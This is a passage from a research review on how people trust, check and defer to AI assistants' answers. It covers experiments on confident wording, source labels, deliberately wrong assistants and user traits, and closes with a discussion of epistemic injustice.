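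These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203. Both are still better than with default wording, but by a smaller margin.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording helped them judge the models better, but it did not make these answers more accurate. Someone who learns that option A is doubtful still has to know whether to pick B, C or D, and participants mostly lacked that knowledge. They agreed with the model in 82% of their responses.

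Matched wording might help more outside the laboratory, where a doubtful user can often ask someone else, such as a pharmacist. The simulation couldn't measure that benefit, and only later experiments have looked at how users act on hedged answers.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test of confident wording because it changed individual words and left the rest of the text alone. Each of its 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind the verdict. In most cases the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then gave the text one of three tones, using words such as these: "might" and "possibly" for hedged,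 "likely" and "suggests" for neutral, and "definitely" and "without doubt" for confident.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. But tone had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. Average agreement was 3.70 out of 7 for hedged explanations and 3.78 for confident ones. Average trust was 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for confident ones.

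Participants found errors in about 58% of flawed explanations on average. That is well above all three error figures, so those figures seem to include explanations with no planted error. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect of tone was strongest for explanations with a missing step.

Missing steps were also the hardest errors to find. Participants noticed only 39.4% of them, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details. A reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but can notice a missing question, such as which blood-pressure tablet the woman was taking, only by knowing that someone should have asked it.

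Confident wording may thus lead people to accept bad answers without making them feel more trusting. Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict nearly as much (4.08) as participants who read sound reasoning (4.21), while those who spotted the error agreed less (3.30). Measuring only trust would have shown no effect of tone. Park and colleagues asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error, a prompt ordinary users don't get. They also studied moral verdicts, on which many people already have firm views, so the effect could be larger or smaller for medical advice.

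A more forceful tone doesn't always make people rely more on an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

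People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Extremely persuasive explanations brought no further increase, although the researchers had predicted one. Accuracy was about the same in all conditions. In an exploratory analysis, the extra reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong.

The model wrote a new explanation for each condition, so the content varied, although average length and reading level were similar. The extreme versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off much as needlessly long words did in Oppenheimer's experiments. And participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that forceful explanations could be wrong. People who ask an assistant for advice rarely get such prompt feedback.

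### When AI systems rewrite each other's text

Several AI systems may now handle a text before a person reads it, for example when one summarises a report and another puts the summary into an email. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied an extreme version of this. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and so on for 100 steps. A last step rewrote the text for a human reader.

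Ten of the starting texts described artificial sweeteners and weight management. They stated the same facts at about the same length, but their wording ranged from "speculative" and "tentative" to "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact". They initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had converged on about 4.4.

About 200 people then read a hedged text and an assertive text on the subject, either in their original form or after the chain of rewriting, and rated each from 1 to 7.

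| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, rewritten | Assertive, original | Assertive, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found both the assertive and the hedged text more credible after rewriting, so they were not just responding to greater confidence. They rated the original assertive text slightly less credible than the original hedged one, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply trusted confident wording. Claims of absolute certainty about sweeteners may sound like advertising. Readers gave the best ratings to a calm, moderately confident style, which the model also tended to produce by default.

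Readers' higher credibility ratings did not come with more willingness to act. Their intention to use sweeteners stayed the same after they read the rewritten assertive text and fell slightly, if at all, after they read the rewritten hedged one.

The chain also removed information, so this did not test wording alone. In a separate test, a news article shrank from about 195 words to 50 and kept only about 9 of 26 tracked facts. Readers of the original answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the rewritten article. The gain in credibility and the loss of facts were measured on different texts, so they don't show that a text became more credible as it lost facts. Readers of the shortened article also rated it as less sufficient, so they had some sense that information was missing.

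### The same behaviour with an AI label

People may also think an assistant is confident because of what they already believe about AI. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven preregistered experiments, first released as the preprint *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*. Each experiment had 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices, mostly visual judgments, and rated how confident each agent seemed.

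Participants' ratings of the agents' confidence were sensible in many ways, since they reflected how hard the choice was, how accurate the agent was and how long it took. But participants consistently rated the AI agents as more confident than the human ones, even when both behaved identically. The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions and was weaker when the agents had to categorise emotions. A further manipulation showed that the effect came from participants' prior beliefs about what the agents could do.

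The experiments kept the content constant and changed only the label, so they isolate the effect of readers' assumptions. They suggest that an answer can seem more confident because it comes from an AI, apart from its wording, which might limit what hedging can achieve. But Colombatto and Fleming measured how confident the agents seemed, and people can think a source is confident without believing it.

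A label had much less effect in an experiment on nutrition advice. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, recruited 828 adults representative of the German population in age, gender and education, and analysed the responses of 774. Each person read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, and a nutritional scientist checked them. Half the participants saw a line under the text stating that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it.

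The label made no significant difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text, or to whether they intended to act on it. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it (d = 0.14). One reason is that many people missed the label. Only 41.5% of those who saw a labelled text said afterwards that it had given a source, and about 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Even those who noticed the label did not find the text significantly less trustworthy, though they were somewhat less willing to share it than those who missed the label.

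The two sets of results are compatible. Colombatto and Fleming asked people to judge the agent, so they had to keep track of who was acting. König and colleagues asked people to judge a text, and a single line beneath it was easy to overlook. An assistant's user usually knows that the answer comes from an AI, which is closer to Colombatto and Fleming's setup. Someone who reads the same answer in a forwarded message may not know. When König and colleagues asked participants to pass on the advice in a message to a friend, only 17 of the 569 who wrote one mentioned AI.

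Each additional year of education raised participants' odds of identifying the source by about 14%, and greater nutrition knowledge also helped. A small written notice may therefore be least likely to reach people with less schooling. However, years of education are only a rough guide to literacy, and König and colleagues did not measure how well participants could read or express themselves.

### When tone made little difference

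*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) provides the main evidence against the idea that confident wording makes people believe an answer. In August 2025, 115 participants saw 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, three for each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The advice was accurate or inaccurate, the wording was confident or tentative, and some replies included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot could not diagnose. Participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

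Accuracy affected trust the most. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, while tone had little influence. This suggests that people judge advice mainly by its content when they know something about the subject, as many adults do about heartburn and fevers. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues used questions that most of their participants could not have answered alone, so the wording was one of the few things participants could use to judge the answers.

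People still missed many errors. Depending on the case, between 11% and 36% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate, and others were undecided. People did worst on the headache with disturbed vision, where only 42% rejected the bad advice.

The disclaimers were associated with a greater willingness to seek a second opinion in some scenarios, but not consistently. Trust was not significantly associated with health literacy, age or previous use of chatbots. On the face of it, the health literacy result counts against the worry that people who find health information difficult are easier to mislead.

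But the study was exploratory, as Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge, and was not designed to settle these questions. Three exchanges per health problem were too few to cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. A confident reply about a rash might therefore differ from a tentative one in its advice and disclaimer as well as its phrasing, which could hide any effect of tone. The strength and wording of the disclaimers varied too. Everyone also saw the scenarios in the same order, so participants may have become more critical or more tired as they went along.

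The result for tone is also hard to interpret because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative. If they didn't notice the difference, the study can't show whether noticing it would have changed their trust. One possible explanation, based on Colombatto and Fleming's results, is that people expect an AI to be confident and hear its hedges as a formality. The tentative phrasing may also have been too mild, compared with the blunt "I am not sure" that worked for Steyvers and colleagues.

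The finding on health literacy is weaker still. Denecke and Gabarron measured it with a single question about how confident participants felt in understanding health information, rather than a reading test, and people with poor understanding may not realise it. Only six of the 115 participants said they were not confident, so the study mostly compares fairly confident people with very confident ones and has almost no information about people who struggle. A sample like this could miss a large effect of low literacy.

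### Polish by itself

Experiments on stated confidence add or remove hedges but leave most of an answer's polish intact, so they provide little evidence about whether polish makes people believe it. To test that, a researcher would have to make the same answer clumsier or smoother while keeping its facts, reasons, length and stated confidence the same.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) comes close to testing this question. People rated posts that AI models had rewritten, and they found those rewritten by Gemma 3 4B, a small model, slightly less trustworthy than those rewritten by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.18 points on the rating scale. Ratings also tended to be higher when the rewriting instructions were more complex. So readers do respond to differences between pieces of AI writing. But the models may have changed the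 posts' claims as well as their wording, and readers judge a LinkedIn post differently from an answer to a medical question.

Without any signal to guide them, the 81 participants in *Beyond "Made with AI"* rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and true summaries at 5.78, a difference that chance could explain. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart. But both kinds of text were fluent, and without a clumsy version, the comparison doesn't show whether fluency misled them. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot a fabrication in any style.

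*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026), presented at the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), describes a planned experiment that would separate these explanations. Participants would read versions of an AI system's output that differ only in fluency, each with the same analysis and the same logical error, and the experiment would test whether they find the error. The paper reports no results, and because the planned participants are professionals making decisions in their own field, even a clear result would not show how polish affects someone who finds the answer hard to read.

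## How often do people accept wrong answers from an assistant, and which people do?

When researchers rig an assistant to give wrong answers, people who consult it usually accept between half and four-fifths of those answers. People who trust AI accept more, while people who enjoy thinking hard or do well on reasoning tests accept somewhat fewer. None of the experiments measured how well participants could put things into words.

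### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five.

In Study 1, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation either way and presented the wrong answers confidently.

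Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

The figure of 79.8% overstates how often the assistant changed someone's mind. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer before the advice, and the planted errors were ones that people often make unaided. Setting the assistant to give wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall. If this affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, accuracy on those fell by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. As a rough estimate, then, people adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers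 the assistant gave them, and roughly 27 of these replaced a right answer they would have reached alone.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They suggest that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative. But every participant with access to the AI got GPT-4o's usual polished prose, so the results show that people deferred to fluent answers, not that fluency was the reason. People might have accepted the same answers in clumsy wording because they thought AI was good at puzzles, or because they wanted to finish. The experiment also recorded what people answered rather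 than how much they thought, so the lack of scrutiny is an inference.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle everyone did without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers when they consulted the assistant (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). The limit mainly hurt people's ability to find the right answer for themselves. Across all three studies, people rejected the assistant's wrong answer and still failed to give the right one in 7.1% of cases, compared with 13.8% under time pressure.

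The 450 people in Study 3 did the puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

| Measure | Study 1 | Study 3, no reward or feedback | Study 3, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong answers when consulting | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
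| Accuracy when it was set to be right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when it was set to be wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants with rewards and feedback rejected more wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers, and when the assistant was set to be wrong, their accuracy was about 19 points lower than on the puzzle they did without it.

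Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so their data can't separate their effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer chosen in advance. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time.

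Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. Participants apparently could not tell from the conversations alone which kind of assistant they had. For medical questions, a test without feedback is more realistic than one that immediately marks answers right or wrong.

### Giving up "I don't know"

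Neither of these papers measured whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In each of five experiments, participants saw six such questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

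The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. When money was at stake, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: recorded answers, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: recorded answers, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
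| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always displayed, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always displayed, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the eight, but the pattern is the same in every row. It also appears in the last experiment, where nobody had to ask for the AI's answer.

Participants answered more questions with AI but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they gave right answers to 27.5% of the questions without AI and only 9.2% with it. So the AI replaced some answers that they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

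Some of this behaviour is reasonable. A person who thinks an AI knows about films has reason to answer, and wrong answers cost nothing in the unpaid conditions. The harm is easier to see among paid participants in the fourth experiment. Those with AI got 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, and declined 7%, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. Those without AI got 27% right and 34% wrong, and lost an average of 0.7 cents per question.

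Money made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often and gave more right answers when they had access to it, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. These results and those of Jones and colleagues suggest that small rewards reduce overreliance a little and quick feedback reduces it much more, though the two papers used different tasks.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered them correctly, so the experiments show how people treat wrong answers, not how often they encounter them. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as trust in AI. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they compared a fluent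 answer with no answer at all.

### Does web search help?

People at home can check an assistant's answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was wrong on three of them. Participants could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

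Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy either, but people who tended to consult other AI tools gave more right answers. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. The first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, for example, were bottlenose dolphins, but many sources credit a better-known study of elephants. Ordinary searches might work better for questions on which sources conflict less, such as whether to split a slow-release tablet.

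Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which presented the same content as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to say more. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.03).

Warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Its estimated effect on agreement was nearly the same when the chatbot was right, though that effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly lower accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's choice could still pick another wrong one. Praise and emojis also differ from polish and confidence, so the result adds little to the mixed evidence on whether polish or confidence makes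 people believe an answer.

The sample probably underrepresents the people who defer most. About two-thirds of participants had a degree, and most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This rule is a sensible way to remove careless respondents, but it may also have removed people who believed the chatbot.

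### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and reasoning ability

Shaw and Nave pooled data from 1,372 people to find out who relied on the assistant most. Overall, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher when the assistant was set to be right than when it was set to be wrong. A ratio of 1 would mean that its answers made no difference. The ratio varied with three traits:

- *Trust in AI.* For people one standard deviation above average, meaning that they scored higher than about 84% of participants, the ratio was roughly 45.
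- *Need for cognition*, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. One standard deviation above average, the ratio was about 13.
- *Fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One standard deviation above average, it was about 11.

Trust mattered far more than need for cognition or fluid intelligence, and its effect was also the most consistent. In Study 1, people with high need for cognition consulted the assistant less, but those who did consult it were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the advice they looked up.

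The link with trust is hard to interpret because participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so having just relied on the assistant might have led them to report more trust. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust afterwards. They found that people who reported more trust agreed with the chatbot more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, so people with little trust rejected some correct answers.

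Fluid intelligence may help people reject wrong answers mainly because it helps them solve puzzles. Someone who has worked out that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs five cents can see that ten is wrong. The same person may have no advantage on a medication question that depends on knowing a fact about the tablet.

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, might work in a similar way. It was also associated with resistance to persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where many of the questions could be reasoned out, but with favouring the overconfident adviser in Price and Stone's experiment. Enjoying thinking may protect people mainly when they can check an answer by reasoning, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

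### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants whose "chatbot literacy" was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of giving the right answer. Literacy did not predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, and it did not significantly reduce agreement with the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that literacy helps people judge the information they find.

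The same three researchers got a different result in another experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this, discussed it with an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained its points in terms of their job or hobbies.

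Of the participants who first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60%, depending on the condition, rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched the other way. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed these decisions. But either one alone made the assistant less persuasive, measured by how much confidence people lost in the experts. The assistant with neither was the most persuasive, though the one with both was not significantly worse.

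In this experiment, people with higher AI literacy were more likely to side with the assistant, even though they rated it as less competent. The flood-barrier question had no right answer, so siding with the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. The earlier experiment measured whether people found the right answer after the chatbot had given a wrong one, and those with higher literacy were more likely to do so. Both results could be true if people who know about AI are more willing to use its arguments and also better at sorting through conflicting information.

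Both experiments measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token", "hallucination" and "transformer". The answers may reflect confidence or frequent use as much as understanding. In the earlier experiment, self-rated literacy was higher among people who used chatbots more often (r = 0.41). Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research that used objective tests and found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Teaching people about AI may still reduce overreliance, but neither experiment tested this.

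### From these traits to less articulate users

None of these traits measures how well someone can put a question or an objection into words. Someone working in a second language, for example, may know what a chatbot can't do but not recognise the English word "transformer". Eloquent and halting speakers can also trust AI equally.

The scores could be misleading for these people. Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence with 13 questions in two minutes. Someone who reads English slowly might score low because of the language rather than weak reasoning. A link between low scores and deference in such a group could reflect reading difficulty, reasoning ability or both.

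It is tempting to argue by a chain of correlations: if less articulate people enjoy effortful thinking less, and people who enjoy it less accept more wrong answers, then less articulate people must accept more wrong answers. But correlations don't combine in this way. If articulacy has a correlation of $a$ with need for cognition, and need for cognition has a correlation of $b$ with accepting wrong answers, the correlation $r$ between articulacy and accepting wrong answers can lie anywhere in this range:

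$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; r\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is −0.3. These figures are invented, but they aren't unusually small for psychology. Then $r$ could be anything from −1 to 0.82, so less articulate people might accept many more wrong answers than others, or many fewer.

To narrow this range, researchers would need to show that a particular group, such as adults with low literacy, differs from other people in the trait on a test that doesn't penalise them for their language. They would also need to show that the trait affects deference within that group as it does among students and online volunteers, and that difficulty with words has no other effect that cancels this one out. For example, a person who finds it hard to type a question may consult the assistant less and so see fewer of its errors. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who rarely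 or never opened the chat did about as well as people without access to it.

A simpler, direct test would measure how well people express themselves, then compare their answers before and after right and wrong advice. To distinguish belief from unspoken doubt, researchers would also need to let participants show doubt without writing, such as by pointing to a face or moving a slider.

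## Why might less articulate users defer more, or less?

Less articulate users might accept more of an assistant's answers than other people do without being any more impressed by its polish. Someone who knows little about medicines, for example, may have good reason to accept advice about tablets however it is worded. Testing whether polish has a stronger effect on less articulate users needs a different experiment.

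Suppose researchers give two groups of people wrong answers in clumsy or polished wording and count how many each group accepts. The table uses invented figures to show two possible results for less articulate users.

| Users | Clumsy wording | Polished wording | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulate | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Less articulate, if only their baseline is higher | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
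| Less articulate, if they respond more to polish | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

If less articulate users have a higher baseline, their acceptance rate is 20 points above that of articulate users, however the answer is worded. If they respond more strongly to polish, both groups accept clumsy answers at the same rate, but polish raises acceptance by 30 points among less articulate users (from 40 to 70) and by 10 among articulate users (from 40 to 50). Articulacy is a *moderator*, a trait that makes an effect larger or smaller, only in the second case. The size of the moderation is the difference between the two effects, (70 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 20 points.

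A researcher who tested only polished answers would find 50% and 70% under either explanation, and so couldn't tell which was right. The experiment has to vary both the wording and the group. Even then, researchers can't randomly assign people to be articulate, so a difference between the groups might come from something associated with articulacy, such as schooling.

The distinction matters in practice because removing the polish would close the gap only if less articulate users respond more to it.

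When the baseline acceptance rate is high, a small percentage-point increase can reflect a strong response. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points, but it more than doubles the odds of acceptance (from 9 to 19). A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points but increases the odds by only half.

### Seven hypotheses

There are at least four reasons to expect more deference from less articulate users, and three to expect less deference or no difference.

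| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readers can't check the content, so they go by surface cues | Polish raises acceptance more for weak readers than for strong ones | Weak readers miss more errors, but polish affects both groups equally |
| People who can't phrase an objection let the answer stand | Higher acceptance whatever the wording, without more private belief | The gap stays the same when people can object by pressing a button |
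| People used to correction by articulate people read polish as rank | Polish affects them more than others with equal verbal skill | Among people with equal verbal skill, this history makes no difference |
| People whose own words come hard are impressed by the contrast | Polish affects them more when they have just typed the question themselves | The effect is as large when they choose a ready-made question |
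| Dense prose is hard for weak readers, so it feels less true | Polish raises acceptance less for weak readers, or lowers it | Weak readers find the polished version harder, but polish raises their acceptance as much as anyone's |
| People whom officials have often failed distrust official-sounding language | They accept official-sounding advice less often than the same advice in everyday words | They accept both equally, or the official version more |
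| Fluency affects everyone alike | Polish has the same effect in every group | A precise experiment finds a clear difference between groups |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Someone might believe a reply less because it is hard to read, but also be more likely to accept it because they can't object to it.

### Going by surface cues

Readers can judge an answer by its content or by its style. Someone who reads poorly can check less of the content, so they may rely more on style. This assumes they don't check the answer some other way, such as by asking a relative or ringing the pharmacy.

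The closest evidence is about people who know little about a subject rather than people who read poorly. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures on subjects such as classic rock and basketball and took a quiz on each subject. Another 160 people then read descriptions by two of these writers at a time and guessed which writer had scored higher.

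These judges were right 65% of the time when they saw one description from each writer, and 74% when they saw twelve. They relied heavily on specific details, such as the name of the person in a picture. This was reasonable, because writers who scored above 90% on the quiz gave about three times as many specific details as those who scored below 50%.

Some of the details were false, however. One writer correctly identified Stephen King but credited King with *Jurassic Park*. In the statistical model that Bower and colleagues fitted, a true detail raised the log odds of a judge choosing that writer by 0.32. A false one changed them by

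$$0.32-0.36\,\theta$$

where θ is the judge's own quiz score. For a judge who scored 50%, a false detail therefore increased the odds by about 15%, compared with 38% for a true one. For a judge who scored 90%, a false detail made almost no difference.

People who know little about a subject give some credit for false details that experts ignore. But the model gave true details the same weight for every judge, so it can't show whether less knowledgeable people are more impressed by detail in general. The surface-cue hypothesis makes a similar claim about polish. Only 14% of the details were false, which also limits what the experiment can show about how people handle errors.

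Poor readers may also know a subject well, so what holds for novices may not hold for them.

### Unspoken objections, rank and contrast

Less articulate users may notice a problem with an answer but leave it unchallenged because they find the problem too hard to put into words, as the woman with the blood-pressure tablets did. This would happen with clumsy answers as well as polished ones, so it mainly predicts that these users defer more overall. If this explanation is right, a button marked "this doesn't sound right" should close the gap between them and more articulate users. It might close only part of the gap if struggling to phrase an objection also makes people doubt the objection.

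The rank hypothesis is that people learn to defer to fluent language through being corrected by people in authority. Teachers, doctors and officials tend to speak fluently, and they have the standing to correct others. Someone they have often corrected may come to treat fluency as a sign that the speaker is entitled to the last word, and may carry this habit over to a machine. People who struggle with words probably get corrected more, so to test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare people who have equal verbal skill but have been corrected to different degrees.

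The contrast hypothesis extends the point from *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* that the effect of ease depends on comparison. Under this hypothesis, an assistant's reply seems easier to read because the user compares it with their own halting message. But participants in the repetition experiments compared statements that other people had written, and users may not compare their own message with the reply. This hypothesis is the easiest of the seven to test, because researchers can randomly assign users to type a question or pick one from a list.

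### Where epistemic injustice fits

Philosophers have also asked why people defer to others who seem more credible. Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for wrongs that people suffer as knowers, and describes two main kinds.

In *testimonial injustice*, prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) gives the example of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whom an all-white jury convicts despite clear evidence of his innocence. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people struggle to make sense of an experience because their society has no adequate concept for it. *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2008) attributes such gaps to the relative powerlessness of the group they belong to.

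Testimonial injustice doesn't fit the woman with the tablets very well. She never sent her objection, so nobody disbelieved it. She gave the assistant too much credibility, but Fricker argues that a single case of excess credibility is not a testimonial injustice, because it doesn't wrong the speaker as a knower. Fricker also excludes innocent mistakes, and it is debatable whether a program can be prejudiced in the relevant sense. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the concept to systems that magnify social biases in their training data.

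The effects of past injustice fit better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that people who are often unfairly disbelieved can lose confidence in their own judgement and give up beliefs too easily. This might raise their baseline deference to any source. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) also describes *testimonial smothering*, in which speakers hold back because they expect others not to believe them. The woman might have needed encouragement if she deleted her message for this reason, but the concept doesn't apply if she simply couldn't find the words.

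Fricker's account of power supports the rank hypothesis. She imagines a society in which women are never supposed to contradict a man. A man there could silence a woman without doing anything, even if she knew that the stereotype behind the rule was false. Similarly, a user might reject the idea that well-spoken people know best but still defer to them. One objection is that this kind of power depends on shared ideas about both parties' social identities, and an assistant has no class or schooling. The user would have to respond to an educated style of speech without there being an educated speaker.

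Fetterolf and Hall argue in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Form of Expression Bias* that hearers may dismiss what someone says because of its form, without assessing the content, as when staff on a development project treat local people's stories as merely anecdotal. Speakers can share this low opinion of their own style. This might explain why a user discounts her own halting objection, but not why she overrates the assistant's reply, because the bias Fetterolf and Hall describe only reduces credibility.

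BroadAgenda recounts the case of Carmita Wood, a standard example of hermeneutical injustice. Wood left her job after eight years because of what people now call sexual harassment. The term did not exist yet. When a claims investigator asked why she had left, she could not describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal.

Wood and the woman with the tablets both struggled to find words, but for different reasons. Pharmacists have a term for slow-release tablets, and the woman just couldn't recall it. Aphasia caused by a stroke also impairs an individual's ability to find words, regardless of how much power their group has. Hermeneutical injustice is more relevant when the assistant, like the user, has no framework for understanding an experience, which *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* calls hermeneutical ignorance.

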